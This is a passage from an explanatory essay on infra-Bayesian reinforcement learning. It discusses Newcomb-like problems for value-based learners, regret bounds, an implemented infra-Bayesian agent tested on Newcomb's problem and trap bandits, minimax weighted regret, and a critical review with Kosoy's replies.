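The best policy is to one-box every time, but a learner can settle on two-boxing if it estimates the average reward of each action, then takes the action with the higher estimate 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. If it starts by favouring one-boxing, it finds that two-boxing yields an average of 14 and one-boxing only 9, so it switches. Omega then usually leaves the box empty. Two-boxing now yields 6 and one-boxing 1, so the learner never switches back, although its average reward has fallen from 9.5 to 5.5.

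Bell and colleagues prove that this is a general problem for value-based learners, which choose actions according to estimates of how much reward each will bring. Their theorem covers learners whose estimates become accurate whenever their policy settles, and which in the limit almost always take the action with the highest estimate. If such a learner's policy settles, it must settle on a ratifiable one, meaning that every action the policy might take has the highest expected reward available, given that the agent has that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, always two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy, so the learner cannot settle on one-boxing.

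The result requires the learner to explore enough to correct wrong estimates of actions it rarely takes. Without that exploration, Bell and colleagues prove only that all the actions a settled policy still takes must have equal expected rewards. Any policy that always takes the same action, such as one-boxing, meets this condition. A learner could therefore keep one-boxing because it never finds out how much two-boxing pays.

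A value-based learner may also never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death is in the same one. Death knows the agent's probabilities and picks a city with those same probabilities. Choosing each city with probability one half is the best policy and the only ratifiable one. A learner that always favours the city with the higher estimated value and explores the other at a falling rate never randomises evenly, so it never settles. Bell and colleagues also construct a problem in which learners that randomise more smoothly fail to settle.

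These results support Kosoy's claim that classical reinforcement learners can fail in repeated Newcomb-like problems, but they do not show that an infra-Bayesian learner would succeed. Suppose an agent explores less and less and comes to two-box almost always. When it one-boxes, it receives almost nothing, because Omega expects it to two-box. A true hypothesis that describes each action separately therefore cannot guarantee more than about 5, which is what the agent gets by two-boxing. The agent has low regret against every such hypothesis, just as it did when its only true hypothesis left the box unrestricted. Only hypotheses about complete policies, including how they randomise, can make it one-box.

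### What deterministic policies hide

Restricting the theory to deterministic policies turns the hard version of the problem into the easy one. A deterministic policy one-boxes in a given situation with probability 1 or 0, so an Omega that reads its probabilities also knows what the agent will do, and the middle rows of the table no longer apply. A deterministic agent can still explore, but only on a schedule that its policy fixes in advance. Omega can read the schedule and fill the box on exactly the rounds when the agent will one-box, so the agent again sees a million for one-boxing and a thousand for two-boxing.

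Infra-Bayesian agents can still randomise by requesting a number from a generator in the environment, but a hypothesis must then specify what Omega knows about the generator. If Omega foresees the number, it knows the act and the problem stays easy. Bell and colleagues consider the case where Omega cannot foresee the number more realistic for AI systems, since a program can act pseudo-randomly while its source code reveals the probabilities.

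Gelb's construction can represent this case too. Suppose the generator produces one of ten equally likely numbers, and the agent sees the number before choosing. A policy consists of ten choices, one for each number, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies. Omega fills the box with a probability equal to the share of numbers on which the policy one-boxes. The best policy is to one-box on all ten. Every other policy two-boxes on at least one number, so it departs from the best policy whenever that number comes up. The problem is therefore pseudocausal in Gelb's sense, and by her convergence theorem an agent with this hypothesis will one-box given enough rounds. So infra-Bayesianism can recommend a policy that the value-based learners cannot settle on, but only if someone has supplied the right hypothesis about Omega and the generator.

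In Death in Damascus, the value of randomising depends on the agent's hypothesis about what Death can foresee. If the hypothesis rules out Death foreseeing the random number generator's output, the agent can use that output to choose its city and will survive half the time. If the hypothesis leaves open what Death can foresee, Murphy lets Death foresee the number, and randomising has the same worst case as always going to the same city. The deterministic theory makes the agent's assumptions about randomness explicit, but it does not determine which assumptions are correct.

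### Regret bounds proved so far

Learnability guarantees that regret eventually vanishes, but not at any particular rate. Published bounds usually limit the total regret over T rounds. If the total grows in proportion to √T, average regret per round falls as 1/√T, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times as many rounds.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, studies bandits in which each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes. The agent picks an arm, and an adversary picks a distribution from that arm's set. Regret is measured against the value of this game, which is the most the agent could guarantee if it knew the sets. For hypothesis classes that resemble classical linear bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of the arm, the thesis gives an algorithm and an upper bound on its regret. Kosoy and Pathak report a regret rate of √T.

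Appel and Kosoy extend this to a much wider range of problems. The first part of their method estimates what will happen, using something like a prediction market in which each hypothesis has a bettor and the odds are set so that no bettor can profit reliably. If the odds kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would make a steady profit, so the odds must come to agree with that hypothesis. The second part chooses actions that either have low regret or help to distinguish between the remaining hypotheses.

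They apply the method to two kinds of problem:

- **Linear bandits.** The bound still grows as √T, but is now proportional to the dimension of the hypothesis class instead of its square.
- **Robust Markov decision processes.** Here the agent sees the state, and nature picks each transition from a credal set. With S states, A actions and T episodes of H steps, total regret is at most of order H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3).

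These bounds cover how much experience an agent needs, but not how much computation. In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak gave the first efficient algorithm for a special case of linear bandits, in which the arms and the outcomes each form a ball. Its regret also grows as √T, and its running time is polynomial in T and the size of the problem. Small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent), make the task NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm probably doesn't exist. In most of their hard cases, finding the best arm is intractable even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. They also give an example where finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

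These bounds are for linear bandits and robust Markov decision processes, not for supra-POMDPs with policies in their states. The bound for Markov decision processes does not carry over directly, because it is for an agent that can see the state, while Gelb's construction hides the policy that Omega foresaw. The robust Markov decision processes also use credal sets for their transitions, and credal sets have no missing mass to represent a contradiction.

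But Appel and Kosoy's general framework seems able to include predictors. They treat an episode of reinforcement learning as a single round of a bandit problem, in which each arm is a complete policy for the episode. A Newcombian problem fits this form because it assigns a distribution over outcomes to each policy. The transparent version of Newcomb's problem, for example, becomes a four-armed bandit. Exp3, a standard algorithm for bandits with an adversary, can then learn which arm is best, with regret that grows as √(KT) for K arms and T episodes. This works even for a perfect Omega that decides based on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, because the agent never compares actions after seeing the box.

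The result holds only if Omega foresees which policy the agent draws for each episode. If Omega knows only the probability that the agent draws each policy, the problem Bell and colleagues identified returns. Exp3 succeeds here without any sets of distributions, so the result shows only that agents can learn about predictors by comparing complete policies, not that they need infra-Bayesianism to do so.

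### The number of policies

Comparing complete policies, or storing them in the state, quickly becomes impractical as episodes get longer. An agent with two actions and two possible observations that acts H times in an episode can face 2ᴴ − 1 situations, so it has 2^(2ᴴ − 1) policies. If it acts three times, it has 128. The last column of the table counts the states in Gelb's construction, where each state pairs a policy with the observations so far.

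| Actions per episode | Situations | Policies | States |
|--|--|--|--|
| 3 | 7 | 128 | 896 |
| 4 | 15 | 32,768 | 491,520 |
| 5 | 31 | 2,147,483,648 | about 67 billion |

If each policy is treated as a separate arm, Exp3 needs about 13,000 episodes to reduce its average regret to 0.1 when the agent acts three times per episode, and about 215 billion when it acts five times, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* avoids this growth by implementing its agent only for problems without states.

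If the class of hypotheses is finite and nothing carries over from one episode to the next, the agent can instead run Exp3 with one arm per hypothesis. Choosing an arm means playing the best policy for that hypothesis throughout the episode. Ten hypotheses need only ten arms, however many policies exist. But the agent still has to find the best policy for each hypothesis, which may require searching the same enormous list of policies.

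The list can be much shorter if the agent knows which of its choices Omega considers. In the transparent problem where Omega's rule depends only on what the agent would do on seeing a full box, the state needs to record only that choice, which leaves two possibilities instead of four. In an episode with five actions, recording one choice would leave two possibilities instead of two billion. An agent that does not know which choice matters could have a separate hypothesis for each of the 31 situations it might face, and another 465 for rules that depend on its choices in two situations. This class is small enough to use, but its guarantee is useful only if Omega's real rule depends on at most two choices.

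## An implemented agent and the cost of worst-case evaluation

Most of the results so far are theorems and hand calculations. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* presents what it calls the first implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, a proof of concept for problems with no states and finitely many outcomes. The paper tests the agent on a version of Newcomb's problem and on several bandits, and the agent maximises worst-case reward in all of them. Two of the bandits show what an agent gains and loses by planning for the worst.

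### What the agent stores and computes

A set of a-measures usually has infinitely many members, so a program cannot list them all. The agent stores only the minimal points that are not mixtures of other minimal points, much as one can store a polygon by listing its corners. The update turns mixtures into mixtures and so never creates a new corner, which means the agent only has to update the stored points.

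The program can combine belief sets by averaging them with fixed weights or by letting Murphy choose among them, and it can nest either kind inside the other.

In each round, the agent computes the lowest expected reward that any stored a-measure gives to each policy in a fixed list. It picks the policy for which this value is highest, draws an action from it, and passes both the policy and the action to the environment. It then updates on what it observes.

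These policies can be random, unlike those in most of the theory. For a single choice between two actions, a policy is the probability of taking one of them, so a short list of probabilities covers the possibilities well.

The team first checked that the agent behaves like an ordinary Bayesian agent when its belief set has only one member. The two agents' results matched exactly on four two-armed bandits with the same random seeds.

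### The Newcomb test

In the team's version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The agent one-boxes with probability p. A predictor of accuracy a reads p and predicts one-boxing with probability

p × (2a − 1) + (1 − a).

A perfect predictor (a = 1) therefore predicts one-boxing with probability p, and a useless one (a = 0.5) predicts it half the time whatever the policy. The prediction depends on the policy's probabilities rather than the action the agent takes. Bell and colleagues showed that predictors of this kind can prevent value-based learners from settling on one-boxing.

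If the predictor's accuracy is a, an agent that always one-boxes earns an average of 10a dollars, and one that always two-boxes earns 11 − 10a. These are equal at a = 0.55. Average reward changes linearly with p, the probability of one-boxing, so every policy earns $5.50 at that accuracy, and one of these two policies is best at any other. The team varied the accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent two-boxed below 0.55, one-boxed above it, and earned the best possible reward.

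This tests whether the program evaluates policies correctly. It does not test learning, because the agent starts with the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, and its measures never change. The team write that "there is nothing to be learned". The belief set also depends explicitly on the policy, so the agent does not need Nirvana or missing mass to connect its choice with the contents of the box. The test therefore does not cover the construction in which Murphy picks the policy that the predictor foresaw.

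The team do not say whether any policy in this test has more than one measure. The set-up does not require more than one, and with only one, the worst case is an ordinary expected value. The team argue that their agent one-boxes for the right reason, whereas an evidential agent one-boxes without modelling the causal structure correctly. The test cannot show this difference, because an evidential agent that compared whole policies would do the same calculation with the same numbers. The team also report optimal behaviour in Death in Damascus and a coordination game, but give no figures.

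The worst-case rule would matter if the predictor's accuracy were unknown. Suppose it could be anything from 0.5 to 1 and could change every round. Always one-boxing then guarantees an average of $5, and always two-boxing guarantees $1. But one-boxing at random exactly half the time earns an average of $5.50 at every accuracy, so a worst-case agent would do that. If the predictor turned out to be perfect, the agent would earn $4.50 less per round than it would by always one-boxing.

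### Two bandits with uncertain odds

In the first of the team's two bandits with Knightian uncertainty, each arm gives a reward of 1 or nothing. The chance of a reward is between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second. A process unknown to the agent, possibly an adversary, sets both chances again each round. The worst-case chance is 0.3 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, so the agent always pulls the second.

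Always pulling the second arm also limits regret. It loses at most 0.3 a round compared with the better arm, when the chances are 0.7 and 0.4. Always pulling the first arm can lose 0.5 a round, when the chances are 0.3 and 0.8. The team compared their agent with Bayesians that were each certain of one extreme combination of chances, and some of these Bayesians pull the first arm. The team acknowledges that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would pull the second arm too. The result shows that a Bayesian's choice depends on its prior, but not that a sensible prior leads to a bad choice.

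The agent never switches, however much reward the first arm gives. If the chances stayed at 0.7 and 0.4 for 1,000 rounds, it would lose out on about 300 in reward. The team defend this because an adversary could make the first arm look attractive and then reduce its rewards once the agent switched. The defence is correct for this belief set, which does not connect one round with the next.

The other bandit allows some learning. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent does not know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the better arm sometimes loses the agent 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has an ordinary prior over which arm is better, but lets Murphy choose whether the world is risky. The team compared it with Bayesian agents that assign a probability to the risky world. A greedy Bayesian takes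 the action with the highest expected reward in each round.

| True chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian, prior of 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

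A Bayesian agent that explored by Thompson sampling (drawing a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting on it) did little better with the badly wrong prior. Its median regret was 595.2.

The figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the trap has a 1% chance of catastrophe. A pull of the trap then yields 9.6 less reward on average than a pull of the other arm, and a pull of the worse arm in a safe world yields 0.4 less than a pull of the better one. On these numbers, the median infra-Bayesian run had one pull of the trap in the mostly risky setting and 99 pulls of the worse arm in the mostly safe setting.

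The agent learns which arm is probably better, then avoids it. A payout makes an arm more likely to be the better one, and in a risky world the better arm is the trap, so the agent switches to the other. It never finds out whether the world is safe, because only the better arm could reveal that.

### How much pessimism costs

Critics complain that worst-case planning makes an agent unnecessarily paranoid. The last two rows of the table support them. A Bayesian with the right prior had a median regret of 0.4, about a hundredth of the infra-Bayesian agent's. The occasional risky world adds only about 6 to the Bayesian's average regret, so the Bayesian also does better on average.

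Whether the caution is excessive depends on how likely the risky world is. If its probability is r, then pulling the better arm instead of the worse one gains, on average,

0.4 × (1 − r) − 9.6 × r = 0.4 − 10r.

The better arm is therefore worth pulling only if r is below 4%. An agent that always avoids it chooses correctly whenever more than 4% of worlds are risky.

By the same calculation, a greedy Bayesian that gave the risky world a probability of 10% would also avoid the trap, without any sets of measures. Only one that was nearly sure that the world was safe would suffer the median regret of 609.6. The experiment shows that the infra-Bayesian agent is protected against a confident mistake, but a moderately cautious prior gives the same protection here, which weakens the case against the Bayesian.

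A defender can answer that the pessimism comes from the chosen belief set and not from the theory. The agent could give some weight to the hypothesis that the world is safe and the rest to Murphy. It would then pull the better arm if the weight on safety were above 96%. Similarly, in the bandit with changing odds, we could add a hypothesis that the odds are fixed. Suppose the agent has estimated them at 0.7 and 0.4. Judging one round at a time, it would switch to the first arm if this hypothesis had more than a quarter of the weight.

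This is a good answer to the claim that infra-Bayesian agents must be paranoid, but it brings back the problem of choosing a prior. The team considers it an advantage that their agent needs no probability for the risky world. But to make the agent do better in safe worlds, someone would have to supply a weight that serves much the same purpose as that probability. The advantage is clearest where a modeller can state limits on what might happen but has no good basis for choosing a number within them.

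More experience would not help this agent, because it avoids the trap and so learns nothing about it. The team concede that regret still grows linearly with the number of rounds. They also list the restriction to small hypothesis spaces as a limitation, and leave multi-step decisions to future work.

### Minimising regret instead

Another response to excessive pessimism is to have the agent minimise its worst-case weighted expected regret. In *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, Halpern and Leung (2013) give each distribution in a set a weight between 0 and 1, with at least one weight equal to 1. They define an option's regret in a state of the world as the gap between its payoff and the best payoff available in that state. For each distribution, the agent multiplies the option's expected regret by the distribution's weight. It then chooses the option whose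 largest weighted expected regret is smallest.

In the main example, a robot falls down some stairs while delivering 1,000 cupcakes. Depending on the height of the stairs, the fall has broken either one cupcake or ten, and the client will accept one broken cupcake but not ten. The robot can continue, go back for new cupcakes, or pay 4,999 to check the damage before deciding.

| Option | Payoff if one is broken | Payoff if ten are broken | Lowest payoff | Highest regret |
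|--|--|--|--|--|
| Continue | 10,000 | −10,000 | −10,000 | 10,000 |
| Go back | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Check | 5,001 | −4,999 | −4,999 | 4,999 |

An agent that maximises its lowest payoff goes back. One that minimises its highest regret checks, because going back would waste a possible 10,000.

Suppose a passer-by then reports that the first 100 cupcakes are intact. This has a probability of 0.9 if one cupcake is broken and about 0.35 if ten are. Halpern and Leung multiply each weight by the probability of the evidence, then rescale so that the largest is 1. The weight on ten broken cupcakes falls to about 0.39. The highest weighted regret is now about 3,900 for continuing, 4,999 for checking and 10,000 for going back, so the robot continues. If it had only conditioned each distribution, without reweighting them, the report would have made no difference, because one distribution would still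 give probability 1 to one broken cupcake and the other would give probability 1 to ten.

A distribution multiplied by its weight is a contribution, so Halpern and Leung use the same objects as the later infra-Bayesian theory. Their update is also the infra-Bayesian one in the special case where branches that did not occur carry no loss. However, their agent minimises regret, while an infra-Bayesian agent minimises worst-case loss. If the robot's payoffs are converted to losses, from 0 for 10,000 to 1 for −10,000, and it minimises worst-case loss with the same weights, it goes back before the report and checks afterwards. It responds to the evidence, but is more cautious than the regret-minimising robot each time.

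Minimising regret also works better for hopeless hypotheses. In a world where every option yields no reward, every option has zero regret, so a regret-minimising agent ignores that world. An infra-Bayesian agent can ignore it only if it is a separate hypothesis with its own weight.

If a fixed distribution generates the observations, the weights of all distributions except those closest to it tend to zero, and the agent comes to maximise ordinary expected utility. Halpern and Leung stress that their update is appropriate only for such stable sources, so it would not suit the bandit whose odds may change every round.

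Despite these advantages, minimizing the highest regret has a drawback, because adding an option that nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose that before hearing the report, the robot is offered a gamble that pays 20,000 if one cupcake is broken and loses 20,000 if ten are. The highest regret becomes 10,000 for continuing and 14,999 for checking, so the robot now continues instead of checking. If the robot maximized its worst-case payoff, adding an option it didn't choose would not change its decision.

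Minimizing regret can also make an agent abandon its plans. In another of Halpern and Leung's examples, a diner is allergic to either MSG or basil but does not know which. The plan with the lowest regret, 5, is to go to a Chinese restaurant and order plain rice, which is safe but dull. Once the diner arrives, an Italian restaurant is no longer an option, so the rice now has a regret of 3 and the stir-fry 2. The diner therefore orders the stir-fry, which contains MSG. The infra-Bayesian update was designed to prevent such reversals.

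The regret rule has a more basic fault when the agent faces a predictor. With the team's Newcomb payoffs and the two states "full" and "empty", one-boxing has a regret of 1 in both states and two-boxing has a regret of 0, so the agent two-boxes whatever the weights. Without Nirvana, the worst-case rule also leads to two-boxing, but the regret rule includes the dominance argument in its definition.

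When a reader of Gelb's work asked how the two approaches are related, Kosoy replied that regret-based rules are poorly suited to learning, and that the closest they come to it is in bandits played against an adversary. In Markov decision processes, she said, an agent can't achieve low regret against an adversary with any realistic amount of experience. Even in bandits, she sees a hidden assumption that the adversary does not respond to the agent. Comparing an agent's reward with what another arm would have yielded in the same rounds makes sense only if the adversary would have made the same choices, an assumption that a predictor violates. The regret in the infra-Bayesian learning theorems avoids this assumption by comparing worst-case values under a hypothesis, so Murphy can respond differently to each policy.

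Halpern and Leung's rule would not have helped in the trap bandit either. If the agent knows which arm is better, pulling it risks a regret of 9.6, while avoiding it risks only 0.4. With equal weights on the safe and risky worlds, the regret-minimising agent therefore also avoids that arm.

### A critical review and Kosoy's replies

A mathematician who spent three months studying infra-Bayesianism published a mostly critical review of it in 2023, but thought the theory well equipped for Newcomb-like problems. The reviewer considered the transparent-box failure fairly minor and thought a little randomness could fix it. The main complaint was that the theory had many definitions and conjectures but very few proved advantages over classical agents. The reviewer advised newcomers to try the underlying problems on their own before learning the formalism.

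Later work has partly answered that complaint with the kind of concrete results the reviewer found missing, namely Appel and Kosoy's regret bounds and Gelb's convergence theorem. Two other criticisms still stand. The reviewer considered traps the most serious weakness of idealised Bayesian agents and noted that infra-Bayesianism was not designed to deal with them, which fits the results of the trap bandit. The reviewer also doubted that real agents come close enough to any idealised model for the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian reasoning to matter, or, for example, that understanding this difference would have helped British generals predict Napoleon's movements. Kosoy guesses that the theory will still give insight into real agents as approximations of the ideal, but neither side has much evidence.

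In the discussion under the review, Kosoy described infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning as a standard for algorithms to meet rather than an algorithm. She granted that Exp3 can already learn in repeated Newcomb-like problems, but called this blind trial and error and said the point is to exploit regularities in the world. The implemented agent has not yet shown that it can do this with a predictor, because it was given the regularity in advance in the Newcomb test.

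Kosoy also defended leaving out problems that violate pseudocausality. She thinks an agent would be "too updateless" if it kept to its plan after seeing something its hypothesis rules out. She considers pseudocausality part of what makes a decision problem fair, and compared the unfair ones to a problem that rewards agents for picking whichever option comes first in the alphabet, which would not show that other agents are irrational. The critic who had objected that the modeller builds in the answer replied that learning agents should be able to solve the excluded problems despite the difficulty. Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem rules this out, but did not offer one.

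Her argument does not fit the transparent-box problems very well. When Omega's rule depends on what the agent does on seeing a full box, the best agent always sees a full box, so it only has to act well on an observation it expects. When the rule depends on what the agent does on seeing an empty box, the best policy includes one-boxing on an empty box, which the agent should never see. Infra-Bayesianism still gets this case right. Any impossibility theorem would also have to exclude learners such as Exp3, which can succeed in the full-box case by comparing complete policies.

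Kosoy later corrected part of her reply, saying that pseudocausality is not quite the right condition in infra-Bayesian physicalism, her extension of the theory in which hypotheses describe the whole world and the computations running in it. She expects a physicalist agent to one-box in a repeated version of the full-box problem, but it could still fail in other problems. Suppose the agent presses one of two buttons and then plays Newcomb's problem, and Omega fills the box only if the agent would one-box no matter which button it pressed. An updateless agent one-boxes, but a physicalist agent might two-box because it regards the version of itself that pressed the other button as "not really me" and therefore as unpredictable.

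The reviewer rejected physicalism for a different reason. Physicalism cannot give any computation a value below zero, so an agent would accept any amount of suffering in exchange for a small benefit, unless the resources could produce something better. Kosoy agreed this is a serious problem. Her best answer at the time was that resources are probably finite, so creating something terrible would use up resources that could have gone to something good. The reviewer did not think that was enough, since an agent might still accept terrible suffering as a means to greater benefits later.
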